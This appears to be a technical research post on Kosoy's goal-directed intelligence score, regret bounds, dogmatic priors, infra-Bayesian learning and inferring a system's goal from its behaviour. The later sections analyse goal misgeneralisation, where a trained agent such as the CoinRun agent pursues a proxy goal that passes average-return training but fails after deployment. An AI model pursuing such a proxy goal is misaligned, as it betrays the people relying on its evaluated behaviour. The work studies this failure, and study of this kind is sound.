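The two criteria disagree in both games, but in the unlocked game the choice between them makes a difference of less than one coin, even over a million pulls. In the locked game, the coin toss halves the worst-case regret but lowers expected utility by four coins, and both the reduction and the loss grow with the length of the run.

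Anyone who trusts the 0.9 probability of world A should choose left. But tossing a coin needs no prior. If world A turns up only three times in ten, the player who always chooses left averages 3 coins, while the coin tosser still averages 5. This protects the coin tosser only on average, since any single game still yields either ten coins or none.

Worst-case regret also depends heavily on which environments are on the list, even those nobody takes seriously. Suppose the list also includes a world C, in which the right lever pays 100 coins per pull and the left lever pays nothing. Always choosing left there misses 1,000 coins, so the policy with the lowest worst-case regret now chooses right about 99% of the time. If world C has a probability of one in a million, that policy earns about 1.1 coins on average, while always choosing left would earn 9. Adding world C barely changes the expected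 utility of either policy. Minimising worst-case regret is therefore sensible when the list of environments is short and well founded but their probabilities are guesswork. With a very broad class, such as all computable environments, the most extreme environments would determine which policy is chosen.

### Passwords

Regret can stay high for a very long time even when every mistake is reversible. Kosoy's example is a terminal that pays one coin per step once the player has typed the right password of n bits, and nothing before that. A wrong password returns the player to the start. This environment is easy by the usual measures, since a program of about n bits can describe it and an informed player can get from any state to any other in about n steps. Yet no policy can guarantee regret that grows only moderately with those two numbers, because the only way to find the password is to try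 passwords, and there are 2ⁿ of them.

With 20 bits, the search takes about 524,000 attempts on average, or over ten million steps of typing. With 40 bits, it takes about 22 trillion steps. The regret per step eventually goes to zero, so the class is learnable, but the guarantee is useless for any run people could carry out.

High regret is a poor measure of the player's skill in such an environment. Suppose the terminal also has a key that pays a tenth of a coin per step, and the run lasts 1,000 steps. The player has time for only 50 attempts at a 20-bit password, with about a 1 in 21,000 chance that one works. The sensible player presses the key and collects 100 coins. Someone who knew the password would have collected 980, so this player's regret is 880 coins, although no better policy was available.

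Kosoy suggests treating the password as random rather than as something to be learned. All the possible passwords can be treated as a single environment that picks one at random, like the hidden coin toss that decided which lever would pay. The benchmark player then has to guess too. It is hard to decide in general which information is random. For this she proposes *sophistication*, a measure that splits a near-shortest description of an object into a program that captures its structure and the remaining random data. The hope, not yet proved, is that regret would then grow exponentially with the random bits but only moderately with the structured ones.

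### A prior that suits the policy but not the world

In all these examples, the expected utility was calculated with a reasonable prior, which Kosoy's definition doesn't require. The assessor ascribes the prior to the policy as part of the witness, and the definition doesn't refer to the world in which the system actually runs.

The witness for the invented board game program with a score of 300 includes a prior over opponents, which might give nearly all its weight to opponents who grab every piece they can. A program that bases its whole play on offering bait could do very well under that prior but lose every game to a real opponent who declines the bait, and its score would still be 300. This is reasonable for a measure of whether a system pursues a goal, since people with false beliefs also pursue goals. But it means a high score is evidence of good performance only if the witness's prior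 resembles the assessor's.

Even a very broad prior, which rules nothing out, doesn't solve the problem, as Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They show that changing the universal machine can completely change how an optimal agent behaves, although it shifts description lengths by at most a constant.

The main construction is a *dogmatic prior*, which can be built for any computable policy π. It puts about 99% of its weight on an environment that behaves as an ordinary universal prior predicts while the agent follows π, but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from π. The other 1% or so goes to the ordinary prior. If future reward is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the expected future reward from departing is less than 0.01, even if departing would in fact lead to the best possible outcome. An agent that maximises expected utility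 therefore follows π whenever the expected future reward from following π exceeds 0.01.

Experience never corrects the agent, because while it follows π, both parts of the prior predict the same observations and their relative weights stay the same. The agent could find out whether the threat is real only by departing from π, which it never thinks worth the risk. Leike and Hutter give the example of predicting a string of bits with a policy that gets every third bit right. An optimal agent with a dogmatic prior for this policy sticks to it, although tossing a coin would get half the bits right.

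"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" concludes that an AIXI built on one universal prior can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score on Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure when the measure's weights come from another universal prior. This supports Kosoy's objection that the measure depends on the choice of universal machine. Her 2023 definition subtracts from the score the bits that a dogma adds to the machine, so a policy can't score highly just because a dogmatic prior was made to suit it. But a policy that scores highly for another reason may still have a poor prior.

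More exploration would help against false dogmas. Leike and Hutter discuss an agent that explores enough for its average shortfall to tend to zero in every computable environment, whatever its prior. This is compatible with what we found about traps because the shortfall is measured differently, by comparing the agent at each step with the best that is still possible from its current position. In the locked lever game, every player has a shortfall of zero after the first pull, including one who has just locked in the wrong lever. As Leike and Hutter point out, an agent can meet this standard by walking into traps, and it has to take exploratory actions that it knows will probably lose it a lot of utility.

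### When every hypothesis is false

A dogmatic prior still gives the true environment some weight. Real agents usually can't give it any, because they can only plan with hypotheses they are able to compute, and the world contains other agents at least as complicated as they are. Kosoy observes that if Alice predicts Bob by simulating him while he simulates her, the simulation never finishes. Learning theorists call a setting *nonrealizable* when the true environment is outside the hypothesis class.

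Low regret under every hypothesis doesn't guarantee that a player will do well in the actual world if all the hypotheses are wrong. In an example adapted from *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, the right lever always pays one coin, the left lever never pays, and the player knows this. After each pull a light flashes red or green, and under all the player's hypotheses the colours are independent random draws. The player pulls left as long as the colours alternate, starting with red. Once the pattern breaks, it always pulls right. If the colours really are random draws, the pattern soon breaks, and the player misses at most about 2.2 coins on average, however long the run. If the light actually alternates, starting with red, the player pulls left forever and earns nothing.

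Maximising expected utility would prevent this mistake, because pulling right is better whatever the light does. This no longer holds if the player thinks its pulls might affect later observations. Suppose the light flashes a message in Morse code: anyone who pulls left for the next thousand pulls will get a large reward. If all the player's hypotheses that predict such messages also make them true, the player will believe the message. When the reward doesn't arrive, a new message can promise a larger one, and the player may keep obeying for much of its run. This requires a contrived prior, and it is an open question whether a simplicity prior would prevent it.

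One repair is to accept some permanent loss. An *agnostic* regret bound has the form

regret over T steps ≤ (a term that grows more slowly than T) + d · T

where d is the distance from the true environment to the nearest hypothesis. If the nearest hypothesis is wrong by 0.02 in the relevant sense, the agent may go on losing two coins per hundred steps for ever. For the alternating light, the nearest random-draw hypothesis gives each colour a probability of 1/2 when the truth is 0 or 1. If we measure d by that error, the bound permits a loss of half a coin per pull. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, add that such results typically need a hypothesis that is approximately right everywhere, whereas realistic approximations often break down outside particular regions.

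### Regret against a guaranteed minimum

Appel and Kosoy instead use *infra-Bayesianism*, in which a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions and the agent prepares for the worst one in the set. In their example, a household robot can describe objects fairly well with fixed probabilities, but it can describe people only by a range of possible behaviour, which may also depend on how it has treated them before.

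For the levers, such a model M might state that each left pull pays with a probability of at least 0.7 and each right pull with a probability of at least 0.4. Within these limits the payments can change at any time, even in response to what the player has done. The best guaranteed reward is 0.7 coins per pull, from pulling left. Regret relative to M is the total of this guaranteed reward minus what the policy earns, in whichever permitted environment makes the difference largest:

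REG(π, M, T) = max over θ consistent with M of ( T · max_a f_M(a) − E_θπ[total reward] )

Here θ is an environment and f_M(a) is the lowest expected reward that the model M allows for action a. The agent doesn't know M. It has a class H of models, several of which may be true, and it needs low regret relative to every true one.

The main bound concerns an algorithm called E2D, short for Estimations to Decisions. It assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the agent knows how observations determine rewards, and that the environment is consistent with at least one model in H. For each true model,

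REG ≤ 2T · dec_ε(H) + α + 2Tδ, where ε = √(β/T)

The algorithm relies on a procedure that predicts the result of each action. With probability at least 1 − δ, β bounds the total error of these predictions and α bounds the total amount by which predicted rewards exceed actual ones. The remaining term, the *decision-estimation coefficient* dec, measures how much reward the agent may lose per round because of models it can't yet distinguish from its predictions.

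For a finite class, Appel and Kosoy construct a predictor that works like a betting market, with one bettor for each model and odds set so that the total wealth stays the same. The bettor for a true model profits whenever the predictions are badly wrong, and since no bettor can hold more than the total wealth, the errors have to stay small. With 1,000 models, a million rounds and δ = 0.001, the terms α and 2Tδ come to at most about 7,400 coins, or less than one coin per hundred rounds. If dec shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, the first term also becomes negligible per round. If dec shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can achieve regret that grows as T raised to a power below 1.

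Appel and Kosoy apply the result to tasks that repeat in episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions. Ignoring logarithmic factors, regret over T episodes grows at most as H√(S³AT), while the best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). Kosoy's earlier *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) had already proved a bound that grows with the square root of the number of rounds for a simpler class of problems. The algorithm for repeated tasks is not efficient, and it is not known whether an efficient one can match its √T growth.

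This repair doesn't solve the problem of traps, although the bound remains true. In the locked lever game, a player who has locked in the wrong lever earns nothing from either action. A model of single pulls that allows for this can't guarantee any reward, so the benchmark is zero and every policy meets it. If the whole game restarts as a new episode, a wrong first pull reduces only that episode's reward, but it is no longer a trap in the full sense.

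Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, present what they describe as the first implementation of an infra-Bayesian learning agent. It handles only problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. The agent can combine hypotheses by averaging them with weights, as an ordinary Bayesian does, or by taking the worst of them when it has no basis for weights. In the locked game with a 0.9 prior, left is worth 9 coins if the agent averages. If it takes the worst case, left is worth 0 and a coin toss is worth 5. Aryal and colleagues report that their agent had lower worst-case regret than classical agents in a test environment where the agents have no grounds for assigning probabilities. The method was designed for such environments, so the result is stronger evidence that the theory can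 be implemented than that it would help in a realistic task.

Preparing for the worst case can also fail to rule out a bad rule. In the flashing light example, a model that allows any sequence of colours rules out the player's odd rule, because an opponent who controlled the light could keep it alternating and hold the player at zero. Now suppose each red flash also costs the player three coins. The opponent's worst option is then to show red every time, which breaks the pattern and makes the player pull right. Preparing for this opponent gives the player no reason to drop the rule, and an alternating light still costs it a coin per pull.

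A model in which every second flash is green would close the gap, because the most harmful sequence it allows is the alternating one. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* shows that a law covering most of a complicated pattern can be enough, provided the opponent gains less from the part left open than from the mistake. Its author considers the guarantees proved so far "pretty weak", and doesn't settle whether any manageable class of laws would cover the environments a real agent is likely to meet.

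## What a higher goal-directed intelligence score says about performance

An assessor who has fixed a goal could report Kosoy's score g alongside expected utility and Bayesian regret. Shimi and co-authors claim in their 2021 review that generalisation, understood as low regret, improves with g, whether g is finite or infinite. This is true when comparing two policies' scores on the same goal. But a low score alone doesn't show poor generalisation, because a policy can generalise perfectly on a goal and still have a score of about zero.

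### Infinite scores

A policy π has an infinite score on a goal when no computable policy obtains as much expected utility. It must then be optimal, because if a better policy existed, some computable policy would come close enough to its expected utility to beat π. With a discount factor of 0.99, for instance, everything after the first 1,000 steps carries about 0.00004 of the total weight, so a finite table that copies the better policy for 1,000 steps loses almost no expected utility.

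Since Bayesian regret is a constant minus expected utility, π also has the lowest possible Bayesian regret on this goal. This minimum can be above zero, as in the lever game, where even the best player misses out on half a coin on average.

This result covers AIXI and similar ideals but no real system, because anything that runs on a computer has a finite score.

The argument for the 2023 formula also has a gap. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* defines g as the least upper bound of the scores over all goals. This bound could in principle be infinite because some goals give ever higher finite scores, and then the argument wouldn't show that π is optimal for any of them.

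### Finite scores on one goal

For finite scores, Kosoy gave the reviewers a short proof, which they printed in a footnote. For a given goal, let c be the complexity of the utility function plus the divergence of the prior. A policy's score on this goal is the length of the shortest program that does at least as well as the policy, minus c.

Take c = 100 bits, as in the board game example, and suppose that policy π₁ scores 300 and policy π₂ scores 200.

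1. Some 300-bit program π′ does at least as well as π₂, because π₂ scores only 200.
2. Every program that does at least as well as π₁ has 400 bits or more, because π₁ scores 300.
3. The 300-bit program therefore does worse than π₁.

Putting these together gives

E_ζπ₂[U] ≤ E_ζπ′[U] < E_ζπ₁[U]

The same steps work for any two scores with g₁ > g₂, so on a fixed goal, the policy with the higher score has strictly higher expected utility and strictly lower Bayesian regret. The proof needs only a complexity measure to minimise, so it also holds for the bounded version, which counts computing time.

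The converse is weaker, because higher expected utility never lowers the score but may leave it unchanged. If π₁ has higher expected utility than π₂, every program that does at least as well as π₁ also does at least as well as π₂, but some programs may match only π₂. The shortest program that matches π₁ is therefore at least as long as the shortest one that matches π₂.

On a fixed goal, g therefore depends only on expected utility and rises with it in steps. Two policies with the same expected utility get the same score, even if they work differently inside. Measuring program lengths on another universal machine can create or remove a difference between two scores, but it can't reverse their order, because higher expected utility never gives a lower score on any machine. This result doesn't cover using another machine to define the prior, because that changes the goal.

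This limits the theorem's usefulness. To show that π₁ scores at least 300, an assessor would have to show that every program shorter than 400 bits does worse than π₁, which requires knowing how well π₁ does. In practice, she will measure expected utility first, find that one policy does better than another, and conclude that its score is at least as high, rather than learn expected utility from the score.

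g adds a comparison with all short programs. A score of 300 on a goal that takes 100 bits to specify means that the policy beats every program shorter than 400 bits, or 50 bytes. A high enough score therefore also guarantees near-optimal performance. If a 5,000-bit program comes within 0.01 of the optimum for that goal, any policy with a score above 4,900 does even better. The threshold differs between goals, and there is no general way to compute it.

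In the unbounded version, which ignores computing time, this threshold may be so low that no real system reaches it. A commenter on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* described fairly short planning programs that search for an astronomically long time. Such a planner comes very close to the optimum, so a system with ordinary computing resources will usually do worse. When it does, its score on that goal can't exceed the planner's length minus c. The scores of a superb chess program and a mediocre one may therefore differ by only a few bits.

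### How much better?

A difference in bits shows which of two policies performs better, but not by how much. Suppose programs shorter than 400 bits win the board game at most 30% of the time. One 400-bit program wins 80%, and no program shorter than 600 bits does better. One 600-bit program wins 81%. A player who knew each opponent in advance would win 95%. The table uses these invented numbers to score three policies on the goal of winning.

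| Policy | Games won | Bayesian regret | Shortest program that does as well | Score g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 35% | 60 points | 400 bits | 300 |
| Strong | 80% | 15 points | 400 bits | 300 |
| Polished | 81% | 14 points | 600 bits | 500 |

Strong wins more than twice as often as Weak but has the same score, because no program shorter than 400 bits matches even Weak. Polished wins only one more game in a hundred than Strong but scores 200 bits higher. Someone choosing by score alone would treat Weak and Strong as equals and might pay a great deal for Polished.

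The stakes can also shrink while the scores stay almost the same. Suppose organisers now cancel 999 out of every 1,000 games before the first move, and a cancelled game counts as not won. Every difference between policies becomes a thousand times smaller, so Strong's lead over Weak falls from 45 percentage points to 0.045. The order of the policies doesn't change, and neither does the shortest program that matches each one. The new prior gives the old environments a thousandth of their former weight, which adds at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, to the divergence, so Strong still scores at least 290. Shimi and co-authors also noticed that a policy can still gain in goal-directed intelligence even when the prior makes the best achievable utility very small.

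Scores based on optimisation power have the same limitation. One example is the version of g in *PreDCA*, which outlines Kosoy's alignment protocol. Such a score rises by one bit each time the chance of a random policy doing as well is halved, whether the policy's utility has risen by half the scale or by a millionth of it.

### Scores from different goals

The proof for finite scores compares two policies on the same goal. Published scores might be for different goals, because the definition lets an assessor choose a different one for each system. Suppose one game-playing program, Rook, plays chess well and draughts badly, and another, Mixed, plays both well.

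| Program | Score for winning at chess | Score for winning at draughts |
|---|---|---|
| Rook | 300 | 50 |
| Mixed | 350 | 200 |

Mixed is better than Rook at both chess and draughts, but an assessor who tests Rook only on chess and Mixed only on draughts will report 300 for Rook and 200 for Mixed. Both scores are correct as lower bounds on the programs' goal-directed intelligence.

The 2023 formula defines g as the highest score a program gets from any goal. If Mixed's g is 200, its score for chess is at most 200. Rook scores 300 for chess, so Rook must be the better chess player. A higher g therefore guarantees better performance, but only on the goal that produced the higher score. It doesn't help a buyer who wants a draughts program, because it doesn't show which program plays draughts better.

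Establishing that maximum would be easy only if Mixed were itself a 200-bit program.

### Zero regret without a score

Stay-left, the policy that always pulls the left lever, is perfect if the goal is left pulls. It makes ten left pulls out of ten in world A, world B and any other lever world. Its regret is zero in every world, so its Bayesian and worst-case regret are also zero. By the standard of the 2021 review, no policy could generalise better on this goal.

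Stay-left still has a negligible score. Suppose, for illustration, that a program for stay-left takes 20 bits and a program that counts left pulls takes 25. We can use the Solomonoff prior for this goal, so the divergence is zero. Stay-left is itself one of the policies that do at least as well as stay-left, so the score for this goal is at most 20 − 25 = −5. For any other goal, the score is at most 20, the length of stay-left's own program.

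Every policy, including the shortest program, has zero regret on a constant utility function, so no policy gets a meaningful score from that function.

These policies score so low because g depends on how long a program has to be to match the result the policy got, whereas regret is the distance from the best possible result. When the best possible result is easy to get, a policy can have zero regret and still score zero. A policy can also have both high regret and a high score. Weak, for example, scores 300 on the goal of winning, although it loses most of its games and has a regret of 60 points.

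Stay-left's low score depends on giving simple policies more weight. Suppose the version of g based on random policies gave every sequence of pulls equal weight. In a game of 1,000 pulls, only one of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sequences is all left pulls, so stay-left would get 1,000 bits of optimisation power. Subtracting 25 bits for the goal would leave a score of 975, and a longer game would raise it further. If policies with short programs get more weight, stay-left alone has a weight of about 2⁻²⁰, so its optimisation power is at most about 20 bits however long the game lasts.

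A commenter on *PreDCA* raised this problem for people. If all action sequences count equally and a life contains enough actions, the best-fitting goal for a person would be to act exactly as that person's brain does. Others replied that weighting policies by simplicity solves it.

### When the review's claim holds

Kosoy's definition passes the review's test for generalisation when both policies are judged on the same goal, but it fails in general, when each system is judged on its own goal. For example, Weak has a far higher score than stay-left, even though stay-left achieves all it could on its goal and Weak falls far short of what it could achieve.

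Even on one goal, an assessor can usually find only upper limits on policies' scores. Suppose the best known limits are 500 for one policy and 300 for another. This doesn't show that the first is better, because someone may have looked harder for a short program that matches the second. To apply the theorem, the assessor needs a lower limit for one policy that exceeds an upper limit for the other.

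The claim also concerns average performance under the prior. Suppose that 90% of opponents are cautious and 10% are aggressive. Strong beats 80% of each kind, while Polished beats 88% of the cautious opponents and 18% of the aggressive ones. Polished beats 81% of opponents overall and keeps its 200-bit lead, but Strong is the better choice against an aggressive opponent.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* raises a related worry about policies that are optimal on average. They do well across a large collection of possible universes, but we observe only one, and it isn't clear why they should do especially well in ours. Kosoy therefore wants guarantees for each environment. She says an agent has learned a fact when its behaviour is optimal given that fact. A player could raise its average, and even its score, by doing better in environments it already handles well, without learning anything about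 the ones where it fails.

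## Testing which of several fitting goals a system pursues

The program Mixed, which plays both chess and draughts well, scored 350 for winning at chess and 200 for winning at draughts. Either goal is enough to support the claim that Mixed has a goal-directed intelligence of at least 200, and "win at both" probably is too. All three goals fit Mixed's behaviour as long as it plays one game at a time. But if it has to play a chess game and a draughts game at once, with one hour on a shared clock, the goals predict different behaviour. Mixed should spend the whole hour on the chess board if its goal is to win at chess, and divide the time if its goal is to win at both. Knowing only that some goal exists doesn't help predict which it will do.

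More observation can distinguish these goals, because they require different behaviour once the clock is shared. Other competing goals fit a policy after every possible history, so they all predict the same actions. Someone who only wants to predict the system can use any of them, but the differences matter to someone who wants to act on the goal. Kosoy hopes to design an AI that infers a person's goal from their behaviour and then pursues it better than the person can. Two goals that fit the person equally well could lead such an AI to very different plans.

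### Can behaviour reveal a goal at all?

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, argue that behaviour and a preference for simple explanations are not enough to infer what an irrational agent wants. They treat a policy as the output of a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner could be a perfect maximiser or a person who plans badly.

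Suppose a player knows that only the right-hand lever pays out coins, but pulls the left-hand one ten times and earns nothing. At least three explanations fit these pulls equally well: the player may want to avoid coins and plan perfectly, it may want coins but always do the opposite of what would get them, or it may want nothing and just have a habit of pulling left.

Simplicity can favour the sensible explanation only slightly. Suppose the shortest program for a policy takes 400 bits. A planner and a reward function that together produce the policy are also a program for it, so no explanation can be shorter than 400 bits by more than a small constant. But "ignore the reward and follow this policy", combined with a reward of zero, also takes about 400 bits. The true explanation therefore has at most a small advantage over one in which the system has no preferences. A few extra bits also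 turn "maximises R" into "minimises minus R", which produces the same policy but attributes the opposite preferences to the system.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and can't get them from behaviour alone. Watching the system in more environments doesn't help, because each of these explanations already fits the system's whole policy.

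Kosoy contrasted her work on goal-directed intelligence with the view that preferences cannot be inferred from behaviour, which she attributed to Armstrong. A commenter replied that this was a basic result in economics, philosophy and decision theory long before Armstrong.

The disagreement is narrower than it looks. Armstrong and Mindermann leave the planner open, whereas under Kosoy's definition a goal gets a high score only if the policy serves it well. "Wants coins but always does the opposite" therefore scores nothing for the player who pulls the empty lever. Requiring the policy to serve the goal well amounts to one of the assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say an observer must add. It is reasonable for a chess program but less so for a person who keeps missing deadlines. Kosoy defends it by arguing that anyone who asks whether an AI is aligned with a person's values already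 supposes that the person has fairly well-defined values. That seems right, but an observer still can't tell from it which of the person's failures are mistakes and which are choices.

### Kosoy's two conjectures

A policy may serve several goals well. In 2020 Kosoy conjectured that for sufficiently intelligent policies the choice between these goals hardly matters. The conjecture was that for any goal and any small tolerance ε, there is some score g such that if a policy scores at least g on both that goal and a rival goal, then every policy that is optimal for the rival comes within ε of the best possible expected utility on the original goal. If the conjecture holds, someone who inferred the wrong goal and pursued it perfectly would lose very little.

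A commenter pointed out that this would not identify the utility function, because different utility functions can share an optimal policy. Kosoy answered that she wanted to produce behaviour that serves the unknown utility function, not to identify it. Ideally, she would observe a policy that is optimal given limited computing power and then find one that is optimal given more. She added that she now thought her formal statement was false, though another version might work.

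She didn't explain what was wrong with it, but Mixed suggests one difficulty. A perfect chess player need not try at draughts, so a policy that is optimal for "win at chess" can be terrible for "win at both", even though one program can be excellent by both standards. This doesn't disprove the conjecture, because scores have a ceiling in games with a best possible way to play, and the conjecture allows g to be set above that ceiling. But it is hard to see why the difficulty should disappear in tasks without a ceiling.

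Her second attempt, which *The Learning Theoretic Agenda: Status 2023* lists as Direction 17.5, simplifies the problem by assuming the prior is known and covering only ideal policies, which exactly maximise expected utility. The candidates for a policy's utility function are those that give the policy the highest or nearly the highest score. Kosoy doesn't expect the answer to be stable for everything, since no single utility function is right for a rock, but she hoped it would be for highly agentic policies. She conjectured that if the same ideal policy maximises two computable utility functions, the two must be *locally equivalent*, meaning that every infinite history has an opening stretch after which one function equals the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant.

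A commenter asked why the condition had to be so strict, since squaring a utility function with values between 0 and 1 leaves its maximum in the same place. Kosoy replied that squaring changes expected values. For example, a guaranteed utility of 0.6 is better than an even chance of 0 or 1, which has an expected utility of 0.5. After squaring, the guaranteed option falls to 0.36 while the gamble stays at 0.5, so the gamble is better.

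In the other question, the same commenter raised a counterexample to the conjecture. If a Go program would never enter some weird position, changing that position's utility from −1 to −1.01 shouldn't affect how it plays. Kosoy agreed that the conjecture was "obviously false" and gave a cleaner example. It starts with any utility function with values from 0 to 1 and sets it to 0 after some action that the policy never takes, leaving it unchanged elsewhere. This can only make that action less attractive, so the policy is still optimal, but the two functions differ after that action.

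She suggested four repairs:

- Let utility depend only on observations, not on actions.
- Use instrumental reward functions, which tie rewards more closely to the state of the environment.
- Compare the two functions only on histories that the policy can actually reach. Kosoy warned that this might be too weak for an AI that is meant to improve on the policy.
- Require the policy to be optimal even after actions it would never take. It isn't clear how to extend this to policies with finite scores.

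Another commenter then found a counterexample to the first repair. In the lever version, a player's utility depends only on k, the number of coins in a row before the first miss, and the two utility functions are 1 − 2^(−k) and 1 − 3^(−k). Always pulling left is optimal for both under a prior that gives most of its weight to a world where the left lever always pays and the right never does. Yet no single multiplier converts one function into the other near an unbroken run of coins, because the multiplier would have to be 1.5^n for a run of length n. The commenter admitted that such a simple policy has a low score, so the conjecture might still hold if restricted to infinite scores, but suspected that this version is false too.

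Kosoy has since marked the conjecture as false and left open whether another version is true. Either way, she expects some ambiguity to remain for policies with finite scores, and thinks an AI could probably resolve it arbitrarily or by being cautious. Being cautious seems safer, because the person may hate to see some of the rival goals pursued.

### Weighing the rivals

An assessor who can't eliminate every rival can still ask which is more probable. *PreDCA* gives a formula for this from Kosoy's alignment protocol, which would use it to infer the goal of the person who switched an AI on. The probability that a system has utility function U is proportional to

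2^(−K(U)) / Pr(a random policy does at least as well on U as the system)

A goal gets more weight if it is simple and if few random policies match the system's performance on it. The base-2 logarithm of the weight is the system's optimisation power for that goal minus the goal's complexity, so the weight doubles each time this difference rises by one.

Stay-left shows how the formula treats new evidence. Suppose, as before, that a program to count left pulls takes 25 bits. The goal of collecting coins also takes 25 bits, and a utility function that assigns every history the same value takes 5. For now, a random policy is a table filled in by tossing coins. The last two columns give the logarithm of each goal's weight, first after ten pulls in world A, then after ten more in world B.

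| Goal | K(U) | World A only | Worlds A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference | 5 | −5 | −5 |
| Collect coins | 25 | −15 | −24.2 |
| Pull left | 25 | −15 | −6 |

In world A, one random policy in 1,024 collects ten coins, and the same fraction pulls left ten times, so the two goals tie. Adding world B separates them, because the stay-left policy collects no coins there. Across both worlds, about 59% of random policies collect at least as many coins as stay-left, but only one in 524,288 pulls left every time. "Pull left" is therefore about 300,000 times as probable as "collect coins".

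It is still slightly behind "no preference". With thirty pulls in each world instead of ten, its logarithm rises to 34 and it is far ahead. But that result depends on treating all tables as equally likely. If simple policies get more weight, the logarithm for "pull left" stays at or below −5 no matter how many times the player pulls left, because stay-left's program is so short. This seems the better answer, because a habit that simple gives no reason to infer a goal.

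When two goals rank all policies in the same order, the formula can separate them only by complexity, because the same random policies match the system on both. Complexity depends on the programming language. If switching languages shifts the goals' relative complexity by ten bits, the odds between them change by a factor of about a thousand. The formula also assumes that the system is good at pursuing its goal. A player who wants coins but is very bad at getting them will look like one who wants something else.

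### Changing the environment

Stay-left's two goals required different behaviour only because the player moved to world B. It is just as easy to find a choice that distinguishes the utility functions in the counterexample to Kosoy's first repair. One such choice is between exactly one coin and a gamble that gives a run of three coins with probability 0.6 and none otherwise. Under 1 − 2^(−k), the certain coin is worth 0.5 and the gamble 0.525, so the player should gamble. Under 1 − 3^(−k), the coin is worth about 0.67 and the gamble about 0.58, so the player should take the coin.

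*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh, 2016) shows that a logarithmic number of experiments is enough to recover an agent's reward function if the experimenter can choose how actions lead from state to state and observes the agent's behaviour in each environment. The experiments can't determine the function's scale or an added constant, because neither affects the agent's choices.

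A small example shows why so few experiments can be enough. Suppose a player values getting nothing at 0, a gold coin at 1, and a green token somewhere in between. The player first chooses between the token and a 1/2 chance of a gold coin. If the player takes the token, it is worth at least 1/2, and the next choice can offer a 3/4 chance of the coin. Each choice halves the range of possible values, so ten choices determine the token's value to within about 0.001.

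This method requires a player that always chooses optimally, because a careless answer to the first question would send the rest of the search into the wrong half of the possible goals. It also can't resolve the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, because a player that always did the opposite of what it wanted would do so in every experiment.

The player must also believe the odds on offer. If an assessor knows neither the player's beliefs nor its values, different combinations of the two can explain the same choices. A player who thinks the two lever worlds equally likely and values all coins equally ranks policies exactly like one who gives world A a probability of 2/3 but values coins from the right lever twice as much. Kosoy suggests trying to recover only the product of prior and utility in such cases. If an experiment openly shows the player which lever pays, the assessor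 no longer has to guess the player's beliefs and can test its values separately.

An assessor can rarely choose environments freely. Amin and Singh also consider an experimenter who must choose from a fixed set, and show that picking the most informative remaining environment each time does nearly as well as the best possible selection. But no selection can distinguish two goals that require the same behaviour in every environment in the set.

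It therefore helps to know in advance which environments can separate a given pair of goals. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives a criterion, using *level* for an environment, *true goal* for the intended goal and *proxy goal* for its rival. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. It is *distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal scores more than a chosen amount C below the best possible result on the true goal.

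In one of their mazes, a mouse should find the cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach the top left corner. If the cheese is in that corner, the same shortest path serves both goals, so the level is non-distinguishing. If the cheese is somewhere else, the level usually separates the goals. If walls close off the corner, no policy can reach it, so all policies do equally well on the proxy goal, including some that ignore the cheese. The level therefore counts as distinguishing, but it is a poor test because a mouse that wants the corner might still wander into the cheese. An assessor should prefer levels where every policy that pursues the proxy goal does badly on the true goal.

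### CoinRun as two regrets

In Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun experiment, every training level had the coin at the right-hand end, so none of these levels distinguished the goal "get the coin" from the goal "go right". The trained agent had low regret for both goals, and further testing on similar levels could not have shown which it had learned. Moving the coin created distinguishing levels, and on these the agent ran past the coin.

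Suppose the agent reaches the end of 95 levels out of 100 and bumps into the coin in 20 of them, while a perfect player could do either in all 100. Its average regret is then 0.05 for going right and 0.80 for the coin. If it had lost its skill and, for instance, fallen into the first pit every time, its regret would be close to 1 for both goals. Someone who measured only the coins would see a bad result in both cases. The low regret for going right shows that the first failure is goal misgeneralisation and not a loss of skill.

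Low regret on "go right" supports that goal only over rival goals that would lead to different behaviour in the levels tested. This is why Langosco and colleagues also needed levels with an end wall that the agent could pass.

Langosco and colleagues also found that placing the coin elsewhere in 2% of the training levels was enough to prevent the problem, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues report. But Langosco and colleagues didn't test a smaller share, and a developer who hasn't thought of the rival goal won't know which levels to add.

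### Why average performance lets the proxy through

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that training for a high average return can produce a policy that pursues the wrong goal. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, a share α of the training levels distinguishes the intended goal from the proxy, and training stops at some policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. If α is no larger than ε, training can stop at a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly.

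This policy is also optimal for the true goal on the non-distinguishing levels, so it loses nothing there. It can lose at most 1 on each distinguishing level. Its average loss in training is therefore at most α, which is within the tolerance. If a share β of the levels is distinguishing after deployment, the policy loses more than βC on average. With α and ε both 0.01, β = 0.95 and C = 0.8, an average loss of at most 0.01 in training becomes more than 0.76 after deployment.

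The bound for single environments has the same weakness, because it also relies on an average. An average regret of 0.01 divided by a weight of 0.01 gives a bound of 1, which is the whole scale and so guarantees nothing. The theorem establishes only that such a policy can pass. Whether training will find it depends on what the learning algorithm picks up most easily.

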